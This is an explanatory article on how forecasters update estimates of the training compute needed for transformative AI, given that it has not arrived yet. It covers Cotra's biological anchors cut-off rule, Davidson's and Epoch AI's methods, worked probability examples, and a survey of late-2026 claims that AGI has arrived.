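# Updating estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI on its absence so far

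## Background: training compute and forecasts of transformative AI

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. No system has had that effect so far, and forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. Some forecasts base the date on training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce an AI model. The forecaster assigns probabilities to how much compute TAI would require, then projects when a developer will be able to pay for it. As developers complete larger training runs without producing TAI, forecasters have more reason to doubt that the amounts of compute used so far are enough. They must then move the probability on those amounts elsewhere, and they have done so in different ways, which lead to different estimates of the chance of TAI in the next few years.

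### Training compute and its units

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by trial and error. In an example from *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary for lay readers, developers train a network to tell dogs from cats by feeding it a million labelled photographs. After each one, the training procedure changes the network slightly so that it does better on similar pictures. Each change takes arithmetic, and the amount grows with the size of the network and the length of the examples, so learning to write scientific papers takes more per example than learning to label photographs.

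Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, in a training run. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) estimated that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP and roughly $1 million to train. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast hardware or a brain works. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra put the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so on her figures a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP on the way to adulthood.

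Totals of this size are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. An increase from 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP is four OOM, or ten-thousandfold. Forecasters usually work with the logarithm, x = log10(FLOP), so 10^23 FLOP becomes 23 and each tenfold increase adds one. An ordinary scale would be impractical because the uncertainty is so wide. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the compute TAI would take spans about 22 OOM.

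### What counts as transformative

The threshold for transformative AI is high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that most readers take the term to mean something much smaller, on the scale of the "4th industrial revolution" of business literature. To show the scale he means, he charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars.

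Cotra quantified this by defining TAI as AI that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, so that it doubled every two and a half years instead of about every 25. For modelling purposes, she narrowed the target to a single trained model that would bring about this acceleration through many copies working throughout the economy. She told Filan that such a model could be somewhat less capable than a human overall, with gaps in some areas and superhuman skill in others.

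Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, whereas TAI is defined by AI's effect on the world. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses "AGI" for programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. A system could outperform experts at a great many tasks and make its developer a lot of money without bringing about TAI under the growth definition.

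### The requirement and the compute available

The compute requirement is the least training compute that would produce TAI with the algorithms of a given year. Nobody knows this value, so forecasters use a requirement distribution, which assigns probabilities to where the requirement lies, usually over x. Cotra based hers on comparisons with biology. These range from the computation one brain performs while it grows up to the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10^41 FLOP. Most of her probability lies between the two, on estimates of the compute needed to train a neural network somewhat larger than the human brain.

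The rest of the forecast concerns supply. Write R for the requirement and C(Y) for the largest amount of compute that a developer could put into one training run in year Y, with both in the same units. Then

P(TAI by year Y) = P(R ≤ C(Y)).

Compute available is money multiplied by what money buys. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated that the largest training run of that year would cost $61 million, and that hardware delivered about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The product is about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Better algorithms then make each FLOP go further, which gives the condition in Epoch AI's model: TAI is achievable in year t if

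A(t) × I(t) × F(t) > T,

where A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, I the investment in the run, F the FLOP per dollar and T the requirement. None of the four is known for future years, so Epoch AI draws values for all of them at random, many times over. The probability of TAI by year t is the share of draws in which the left side exceeds the right.

The factors add on a logarithmic scale. According to Epoch AI's 2022 visual guide to Cotra's report, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Before any factor reaches its limit, those rates are 0.12, 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.15 OOM a year, or about 0.4 OOM together. A requirement ten times larger therefore becomes affordable about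 two and a half years later. These rates are assumptions made in 2020, not measurements of what followed.

Forecasts with this structure can still differ widely. Cotra's calculation gave a median year of 2052. Epoch AI's calculation used 2023 inputs and a different method for estimating the distribution of compute requirements. It gave a median of 2029, though Epoch AI warned readers not to take the result as its authors' overall view.

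Cotra used the date when a large enough training run becomes affordable as a proxy for the date when TAI arrives, and named reasons why TAI could come later or earlier. Developers might have the compute but lack suitable data or training environments, which would make TAI later than the forecast. Or a set of cheaper, specialised models might transform the economy before any single model could, which would make it earlier. Karnofsky lists the assumption that compute is the bottleneck as one reason Cotra's forecast could be too aggressive. This assumption also affects how much to update on TAI's absence, because a large run that does not produce TAI is weaker evidence about the compute requirement if something other than compute is holding TAI back.

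### Physical and effective compute

Algorithms improve, so reaching a given result takes fewer physical FLOP over time. An estimate of the compute required is therefore ambiguous unless it states which year's algorithms it assumes. Cotra's distribution assumes 2020 algorithms and Epoch AI's assumes 2023 algorithms, so a requirement of 10^30 FLOP in Cotra's distribution would be a smaller number in Epoch AI's.

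Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated base year. Equivalently, it is the physical compute that the same performance would have taken with the base year's algorithms. A run of 10^26 physical FLOP, with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020, amounts to 10^27 effective FLOP in 2020 terms. A forecaster can lower the compute requirement each year as algorithms improve and compare it with physical compute, or hold the requirement fixed and compare it with effective compute. Both methods give the same answer, but mixing them causes errors. For example, comparing a new run's physical FLOP with a distribution in 2020 terms understates how much of the distribution the run has tested.

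The correction for efficiency gains is uncertain because those gains have to be estimated, whereas physical FLOP can be calculated from hardware and running time. Epoch AI started from a study of computer vision that found progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, or about 0.7 to 2.3 OOM over three years. It then applied a further multiplier, based on an internal poll, because progress towards transformative models might be faster or slower than progress in vision. Forecasters who agree on the size of every training run can therefore still disagree by more than an order of magnitude about how far up the distribution of compute requirements those runs have reached.

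### The update in symbols

The probabilities here are degrees of belief. The requirement for a given year's algorithms is some fixed number, and the distribution describes the forecaster's ignorance of it. Let f(x) be the prior density, the probability per OOM that the forecaster gave to a requirement of x before considering the evidence. Let L(x) be the likelihood: the probability of seeing no TAI so far if the requirement is in fact x. Bayes' rule gives the revised density, or posterior:

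posterior(x) = f(x) L(x) / ∫ f(u) L(u) du.

The numerator reduces the probability of each candidate requirement according to how poorly it fits the absence of TAI. The denominator is the total probability left after these reductions, and dividing by it makes the posterior sum to one. All the contentious assumptions about the evidence are in L. L is 1 for requirements far above the frontier (the compute of the largest run completed so far), since nobody would expect TAI from runs that fall far short of the requirement. It should be small for requirements far below the frontier, but how small, and how quickly it rises to 1 as the requirement increases, depends on how thoroughly developers have tried what each level of compute allows.

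The simplest choice is a hard cut, with L equal to 0 below the frontier and 1 above it. The forecaster then deletes the probability below the frontier (truncation) and scales up the rest by a common factor (renormalisation).

The survival probability S(x) is the probability, under the original distribution, that TAI has not arrived by the time the frontier reaches x. Under the hard-cut assumption that TAI arrives as soon as a run meets the requirement, S(x) equals the prior probability that the requirement lies above x. After cutting the distribution at x, the forecaster divides the remaining distribution by S(x). The hazard rate, f(x)/S(x), is the probability of TAI per additional OOM, given that it has not arrived yet. Converting this rate to a probability per year requires knowing how fast the frontier is moving.

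An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the requirement lies between 10^24 and 10^34 effective FLOP and spreads the probability evenly, 10% to each of the ten OOM. The frontier then moves from 10^24 to 10^26 without TAI. A hard cut removes 20%, so S is 0.8, and each of the eight remaining OOM rises from 10% to 0.10/0.80 = 12.5%. That is the hazard rate for the next OOM. Had the forecaster overlooked a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, so that the effective frontier really stood at 10^27, the correct figure would be 0.10/0.70, or 14.3%. Further along the same distribution the numbers climb steeply:

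| OOM passed without TAI | Survival probability | Chance of TAI in the next OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 20% | 50% |

Repeated failure makes success in the next step more likely because the forecaster is certain that the requirement is no higher than 10^34, so the probability is spread over fewer and fewer remaining OOM. With a long upper tail in place of that ceiling, the hazard rate would rise more slowly, or not at all. The median requirement, meanwhile, rose from 10^29 before the first two OOM passed to 10^30 after them. Since the frontier gained two OOM and the median only one, the distance between them shrank from five OOM to four.

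A softer likelihood changes the result slightly. If the forecaster thinks developers have barely explored what runs between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP can do, they might set L at 0.5 for that OOM. It then keeps half of its 10%, which leaves a total of 85%. After rescaling, that OOM has 5.9% and each OOM above it has 11.8%, so there is still some chance that TAI could come from a run no larger than those already completed.

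Forecasters have used methods from three works to update estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI) on its absence so far. Cotra starts with a probability distribution over compute requirements, removes the probability assigned to levels that past training runs had already reached, reduces it for levels somewhat above them, and rescales the rest. Davidson starts without an estimate of the requirement and treats increases in research inputs, including compute, as trials that might have produced AGI but have so far failed. Epoch AI models the arrival of TAI as a random event whose rate depends on the size of training runs, so each run without TAI, and the time that passes before the next run, gradually reduces the probability at the low end of the distribution.

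## When a compute level counts as tried without success

All three methods start from the observation that developers have completed training runs up to a certain size and transformative AI (TAI) has not arrived. Davidson, in his report for Open Philanthropy, simplified this by imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly figures on the inputs to AI research and the news that nobody has built AGI. How much that person should learn from the news depends on how surprising the news would be if the inputs had been sufficient. It would not be very surprising if nobody had used the inputs in the right way, or if a success took years to show.

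### The efficient-markets argument

In 2020, Cotra took AlphaStar, trained with 10^23 FLOP, as her reference point for the training compute developers had already used. She argued that a transformative model was unlikely to need only that much, or a few orders of magnitude (OOM) more. If it did, she would have expected some company to have trained one by then, or at least to have trained models with massive economic impact, and neither had happened. She called this an "efficient markets" argument. In an efficient market, competing investors have already taken any obvious profit, and a model that could multiply economic growth would have earned an enormous profit on the roughly $1 million spent on AlphaStar.

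The inference assumes that companies could afford the compute, that at least one would have used it for the right kind of run, and that a success would have been visible by the time Cotra wrote. All three assumptions become harder to defend as compute rises, and Cotra treated the evidence as nearly conclusive at 10^23 FLOP, weakening to no evidence at 10^27.

### Affordable compute and spent compute

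AlphaStar's figures imply a price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, so in 2020 a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost $100 million and a run of 10^27 FLOP $10 billion. The largest technology companies had that much money, but a run that no one attempted is much weaker evidence about the compute requirement than a completed run that produced nothing transformative. The completed run bears directly on the requirement, while the untried run requires the forecaster to argue that someone would have paid for it had they expected it to work. Cotra made this a condition of her argument, since she thought companies would have spent far more than $1 million "if they had reason to expect substantial profit".

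They may well have lacked that reason, because if 10^26 FLOP would have sufficed in 2020, it is hard to see how anyone could have known without trying something close to it. Developers' later spending fits this reading. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million, less than a hundredth of the $10 billion that 10^27 FLOP would have cost at AlphaStar's price. A forecaster should therefore reduce the probability only a little for compute that companies could have bought but did not.

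At low compute levels the premise is much safer, and it becomes safer with time. On Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a run of AlphaStar's size cost about $250,000 in 2023. Many more groups can pay that than could pay $1 million, so evidence about a compute level keeps accumulating after the frontier has passed it. This is why Epoch AI's model also counts the time spent at each level. Later attempts also use better algorithms. If 10^23 FLOP falls short with the algorithms of 2023, it would have fallen short with those of 2020, so a later failure still counts against a requirement stated in terms of 2020 algorithms.

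### One run tests one recipe

AlphaStar was trained to play a game, so it could not have written software or answered customers' calls, however much compute its training had used. Its lack of economic effect is therefore almost no evidence about what 10^23 FLOP could do if used to train something else. The compute requirement is the minimum over many possible recipes, or choices of training data and tasks, and each training run tries only one.

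Cotra's formula for the training compute of a neural network shows how much room there is:

training FLOP = F × H × K P^α.

F is the compute the model uses per second of its experience. H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. K P^α is the number of horizons of experience needed to train a model with P parameters, where K and α are constants that researchers estimate from existing models. A developer can use the same total compute to train a large model on short tasks or a smaller one on long tasks. Cotra considered every horizon from one second to several years plausible, a range of more than seven OOM, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. If TAI requires training on long tasks, even many past runs on short tasks have barely tested whether the amount of compute they used is enough for TAI.

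Companies had begun to try more commercial recipes by July 2020. Cotra mentioned TabNine, a code-completion service built on a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters and tuned on about 2 million files of code. Microsoft had trained a similar system on 1.2 billion lines of code. She thought such models were already a little useful for routine programming. The incentive in her argument was therefore real, but companies had only just started exploring. The case against a requirement near 10^23 FLOP is stronger today mainly because developers have since trained many other kinds of model at that scale and above.

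### The delay between training and visible effects

A large training run is usually only the first step towards a useful product. Cotra's sketch for automating customer-service calls begins with a model trained on text from the internet. The developer then tunes it on transcripts of real calls, connects it to live speech, and keeps improving it with ratings from supervisors and customers. Someone who judged the compute level after the first step would see a model that writes passable English but doesn't yet handle calls.

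The software used to run a model can make a large difference to its score. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports the model's results on a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. With ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With software that also preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions, it scored 98.6% at the same effort setting. A forecaster who had seen only the first result would have underrated what the training run had achieved.

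Developers also hold models back. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Researchers from the nonprofit evaluator METR learned that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had three unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders could not have counted those runs as failures, because they did not know what the models could do. Economic statistics lag even further, so a model that finished training in October could hardly have affected that year's growth figures, however capable it was.

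So the absence of visible effects is evidence about an older frontier than the current one. Suppose, for illustration, that effects take two years to appear and that the largest runs grow by half an OOM a year. Their absence today is evidence about compute levels at least one OOM below the current frontier, and almost no evidence about levels closer to it.

### How the definition changes the evidence

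Cotra, Epoch AI and Davidson each set a different threshold, so a system can fall short of one while it remains unclear whether it meets another. Cotra's threshold is a tenfold increase in growth, modelled on the industrial revolution. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, she explained that growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before that revolution to roughly 1% after it. A similar jump today would take world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. However, her definition covers systems *capable* of causing this, so a model could qualify before it was widely deployed. Ordinary growth figures therefore show that no such system has been at work in the economy for long, but one could already exist.

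Epoch AI also describes transformative AI conditionally, as AI that would cause a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" if people deployed it widely, and gives no growth rate. Its model uses a narrower test. Epoch AI took scientific research as its example of a transformative task and estimated the compute an AI would need to produce work that a human judge could not reliably tell from an expert's. An observer can check whether an AI passes this test without waiting for economic statistics, but passing would not guarantee the economic change.

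Davidson's AGI must match humans at virtually any cognitive task, at no greater cost. It could exist without any change in the economy. But a system does not qualify if it fails at even one class of tasks or costs too much to run, so the absence of AGI is fairly easy to establish. For the same reason, TAI could arrive without AGI if AI brought about explosive growth through research and software but still could not do some cognitive tasks.

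The choice of threshold also affects how much probability an update removes. A lower threshold puts more of the requirement distribution at low compute levels, so a failed run removes more probability, but it is harder to be sure that the run failed. With a demanding threshold, the failure is clear, but the forecaster had less probability at those levels to remove. It is a mistake to judge failure by one threshold and update a distribution based on another, for example by observing that nobody has built AGI in Davidson's sense and then cutting a distribution for the compute that would produce fast growth.

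### Whether TAI or AGI exists at the end of 2026

Several prominent people in the industry say that AGI already exists. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing sceptic, made the same complaint and said that Astra met only one or two of his ten criteria, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

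OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and its published results make that claim difficult to defend under a strict definition. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* that Astra scored 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows and 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks. ARC Prize, whose games Astra had nearly mastered, stated that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games are closed and deterministic, with fixed goals, whereas the real world is open-ended.

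Later models have narrowed the gap. In November Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* and called it "almost" AGI, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. In a trial that comes close to Epoch AI's test, he asked the model to find an open question in his field, gather data and write the paper. The paper, on whether cheaper registration leads to more new companies, had a clever design and was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. It was also 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing, and Mollick judged it unpublishable as it stood. This was one informal trial by one expert, but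 it suggests that AI research output is now close enough to professional standard for the absence to be a matter of judgement.

The dispute has since moved on to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. On 20 November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, but named no model (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there are still no cars that drive themselves in all conditions and no robots that can match an eight-year-old (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). The lack of such robots is a serious objection under a growth definition, because so much of the world's output involves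 physical work. It matters less for Davidson's AGI, which has to perform only cognitive tasks.

World growth remains ordinary. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1% a year, the economy doubles in about 23 years, compared with two and a half years in Cotra's definition of TAI. But her 2020 argument also relied on the absence of any massive economic impact short of TAI, which is harder to claim now. IMF economists credit the AI boom with offsetting damage from higher oil and gas prices. The boom includes heavy demand for chips and other equipment, so it partly reflects what investors expect AI to do later.

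The best evidence of acceleration comes from inside the AI companies. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express reported that since October 2025 the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Human researchers remained in control of the work. METR acknowledged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

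Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In July it concluded that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible. In a remark quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), Cotra, who now works at METR, says Anthropic appears to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development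 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what the models do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. His measure was the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the models could complete with 80% success. At OpenAI, that length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the forecasts he examined. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy cannot explain the shortfall, because these companies have early access to the models and strong reasons to use them.

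There is therefore good evidence that AGI, as Davidson defines it, does not exist at the end of 2026. The growth figures show no sign of TAI either, and a doubled pace of research at one company is far from a tenfold increase in world growth. The remaining doubt is mostly about the newest and unreleased models, which might meet Cotra's or Epoch AI's conditional definitions if companies deployed them widely.

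### Updating on an uncertain observation

A forecaster can put doubts about the second and third premises into the likelihood L(x). Let r(x) be the probability that somebody would have made the right kind of run if x were enough, and v(x) the probability that the success would have become visible by now. Then

L(x) = 1 − r(x) v(x).

If r and v are both 1, the update is the same as the hard cut. For compute that companies could afford but did not buy, r is small. For a level that the frontier reached only recently, v is small. In the invented example from the background section, each OOM between 10^24 and 10^34 FLOP starts with 10% of the probability, and the frontier has moved up to 10^26. With r = 0.7 and v = 0.8 for the two lowest OOM, L is 0.44, so each keeps 4.4%. After rescaling, each has 5.0% and each of the eight higher OOM has 11.3%, compared with 0% and 12.5% under the hard cut.

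A different doubt is whether a system that everyone can see, such as Astra, already qualifies. Here the forecaster is unsure of the observation itself. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases: work out the distribution for each possibility and average the two. If q is the forecaster's final probability that TAI is absent,

new probability of x = q × P(x given no TAI) + (1 − q) × P(x given TAI).

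With the hard cut and q = 0.95, 5% of the probability stays below the frontier and each higher OOM gets 11.9%. With q = 0.8, the distribution does not change, because the forecaster already gave an 80% chance that the requirement was above 10^26 FLOP. If q is below 0.8, the distribution shifts towards lower requirements. Small doubts about whether TAI is absent therefore matter most to forecasters who thought the runs so far were unlikely to produce it. Someone who put 5% of the distribution below the frontier and is 95% sure that TAI is absent has no reason to update.

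The forecaster must not count the same doubt twice. The possibility that a laboratory has a secret model already lowers v, so it should not also lower q. Doubt about the meaning of "transformative" should not affect either number. Someone who thinks that Astra meets OpenAI's charter definition but not Davidson's has made definite observations about two targets, and needs a separate requirement distribution for each.

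## Cutting off and rescaling: the 2020 biological anchors report

Cotra's 2020 report uses a single rule for the likelihood L(x), which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over four orders of magnitude (OOM). She did not separately estimate how likely companies were to have tried each level of compute and how quickly a success would have become visible. She applied the rule to each of her distributions and considered how much probability each one lost when deciding how much to trust it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the report the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s, but describes its headline date, around the 2050s, as no longer plausible.

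### The six hypotheses

Cotra drew six requirement distributions, each on the assumption that a particular comparison with biology is the right guide.

The Lifetime Anchor requires the least compute. It starts from the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs by adulthood. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary, to get a median of 10^27 FLOP. She chose to scale it up partly because the models of the time needed far more experience than a person gets. AlphaStar was trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes, and GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text. A brief comparison of technology with nature also suggested that human products cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make than their natural counterparts.

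The three neural-network hypotheses start from the brain's computing speed instead of its total computation over a lifetime. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would use about 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain, and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The compute needed to train it then depends mostly on the effective horizon, or how long useful feedback takes. The median requirement is 10^31 FLOP for horizons between one second and 17 minutes (Short Horizon), 3 × 10^34 FLOP for horizons up to about 12 days (Medium Horizon), and 10^38 FLOP for horizons up to 32 years (Long Horizon).

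The Genome Anchor assumes the same speed and a horizon of one to 32 years. It has far fewer parameters, one for each of the 750 million bytes of information in the human genome. Its median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The Evolution Anchor, based on the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons, has a median of 10^41 FLOP.

All these medians are far above AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP. But the distributions are wide, and the lower tails of the Lifetime and Short Horizon distributions include amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020.

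### The cut between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP

Cotra assumed "perfect evidence" against requirements below 10^23 FLOP and no evidence against requirements above 10^27, and "interpolated log-linearly" between the two. With x = log10(FLOP), that gives

L(x) = 0 for x < 23,

L(x) = (x − 23)/4 for 23 ≤ x ≤ 27,

L(x) = 1 for x > 27.

She stated the rule in words, so the formula is an interpretation. The other reading of "log-linearly", a straight line in the logarithm of the likelihood, cannot work here because L is 0 at the lower end and zero has no finite logarithm.

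For example, suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly from 10^21 to 10^31 FLOP, with 10% in each OOM. L rises steadily within each OOM between 10^23 and 10^27, so the share of an OOM's probability that remains is the value of L at that OOM's midpoint.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Before | Share kept | After the cut | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 to 10^23 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
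| 10^23 to 10^24 | 10% | 0.125 | 1.25% | 2.1% |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 10% | 0.375 | 3.75% | 6.3% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 10% | 0.625 | 6.25% | 10.4% |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 10% | 0.875 | 8.75% | 14.6% |
| 10^27 to 10^31 | 40% | 1 | 40% | 66.7% |

The cut removes 40% of the probability. Dividing the remaining 60% by 0.6 brings the total back to 100%, and the median rises from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. A hard cut at 10^23 would have removed only 20% and raised the median to 10^27.

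The probability in the 10^25 to 10^26 row rises slightly, from 10% to 10.4%, even though the evidence counts against these requirements. This is because rescaling divides everything by 0.6, the average of L over the whole distribution. A requirement becomes less probable only if its own L is below that average, which in this example means a requirement below about 10^25.4 FLOP.

The slope is easier to judge in dollars. At AlphaStar's price, 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million, and L is 0.25 there. This means that if $10 million of compute would have been enough for transformative AI, there is a 75% chance under the rule that the world would have known by mid-2020. The chance is 50% for a $100 million run and 25% for a $1 billion run. These chances are high, given that nobody was known to have attempted such runs. A forecaster who thinks companies had no good reason to try them would make L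 rise faster, perhaps reaching 1 at 10^25 FLOP.

Assigning zero probability below 10^23 FLOP also goes further than the evidence supports, because developers had tried only a few recipes at that scale. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so someone who took the zero literally could not later learn that 10^22 FLOP would have been enough with the right training data. A small positive probability would avoid this and change little else. Cotra offered the procedure only as a loose approximation to a Bayesian update.

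The cut applies to requirements that assume 2020 algorithms. Cotra noted that her distributions for later years may include values below 10^23 FLOP, because algorithms improve. This is consistent with the cut, because nobody in 2020 could have tried 10^22 FLOP with algorithms that did not exist yet.

### How much probability the cut removed

The rule removed about 30% of the probability in the Lifetime Anchor distribution and about 10% in the Short Horizon distribution. Cotra described the other four distributions as "virtually unaffected", with losses below 5%. The Lifetime Anchor's median rose from about 10^27 to about 10^28 FLOP.

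These figures fit the straight-line formula. Cotra's Lifetime distribution has a long tail on the high side and falls more steeply on the low side, where the cut applies. A symmetrical bell curve with a median of 10^27 FLOP and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude is a rough stand-in for it. The formula removes 27% of this curve and moves the median to 10^28 FLOP. A hard cut at 10^23 FLOP would remove 9%, and one at 10^27 FLOP would remove half.

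The match depends partly on the chosen width. Cotra multiplied the brain's lifetime computation by a factor with a skewed distribution, whose standard deviation she gave as about five OOM. A symmetrical curve that wide would lose 35% of its probability, and its median would move past 10^29. With both widths, though, the straight-line rule comes closer to her 30% than a hard cut at either end.

### Why the weights should change too

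Rescaling each distribution separately uses only part of the evidence. Under the Lifetime Anchor, there was about a 30% chance that TAI would arrive by mid-2020, while under the Evolution Anchor the chance was close to zero. The absence of TAI is therefore mild evidence for the Evolution Anchor over the Lifetime Anchor.

Let f_h(x) be the distribution under hypothesis h before the cut, and w_h the forecaster's probability that h is the right hypothesis. The share of the distribution that survives is

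S_h = ∫ f_h(x) L(x) dx,

and Bayes' rule gives the new weight as

w_h S_h / Σ w_k S_k,

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Suppose that a forecaster considers only the Lifetime and Evolution Anchors and gives each 50%. With S at 0.7 and 1, the weights become 0.35 and 0.50 before rescaling, or 41% and 59% after it. Leaving them at 50% would throw away the evidence about which hypothesis is right.

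Anyone who has already chosen weights from before the update can add the weighted distributions together first, then cut and rescale the combined curve once, and get the same answer. The hypotheses that lose the most probability automatically end up with smaller shares of the total.

Cotra's charts do not show this loss. Her plotting software scales every histogram to an area of 1, both before and after the cut. When the lower part of the Lifetime curve is removed, the rest becomes taller, so at a glance the hypothesis that fits the evidence worst seems to have gained. She pointed this out and said she had allowed for the loss when she weighted the hypotheses.

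### The final weights

Cotra set the weights by judgement rather than with the formula. She started with the highest anchor, giving a 90% probability that the Evolution Anchor's compute or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms, because machine learning had already matched some animal abilities with vastly less computation than evolution used. On her figures, AlphaStar's entire training took less computation than all nervous systems perform in one second. She could see a case for a 25% chance, instead of 10%, that the requirement was even higher, but not for 50%.

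She then put the probability that the Long Horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work at 80%, though she could see how someone might say one third. She gave 65% in total to the four hypotheses requiring less compute than Long Horizon, 15% to Long Horizon and 10% to the Evolution Anchor.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement before the cut (FLOP) | Probability removed by the cut | Final weight |
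|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime Anchor | 10^27 | about 30% | 5% |
| Short Horizon | 10^31 | about 10% | 20% |
| Genome Anchor | 3 × 10^33 | under 5% | 10% |
| Medium Horizon | 3 × 10^34 | under 5% | 30% |
| Long Horizon | 10^38 | under 5% | 15% |
| Evolution Anchor | 10^41 | under 5% | 10% |
| Higher than all six | none given | none | 10% |

Epoch AI's 2022 guide swaps the weights for Short and Long Horizon, listing Short at 15% and Long at 20%. The table uses the weights from Cotra's own text.

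Cotra gave Medium Horizon the most weight. Training a model directly on learning new skills over months or years would put the requirement in the Long Horizon range, but she expected that developers could shorten the horizon by breaking tasks into parts or by using human feedback as an early signal of success. She found it easier to believe that such methods would save two or three OOM than the five or six needed to reach the Short Horizon range.

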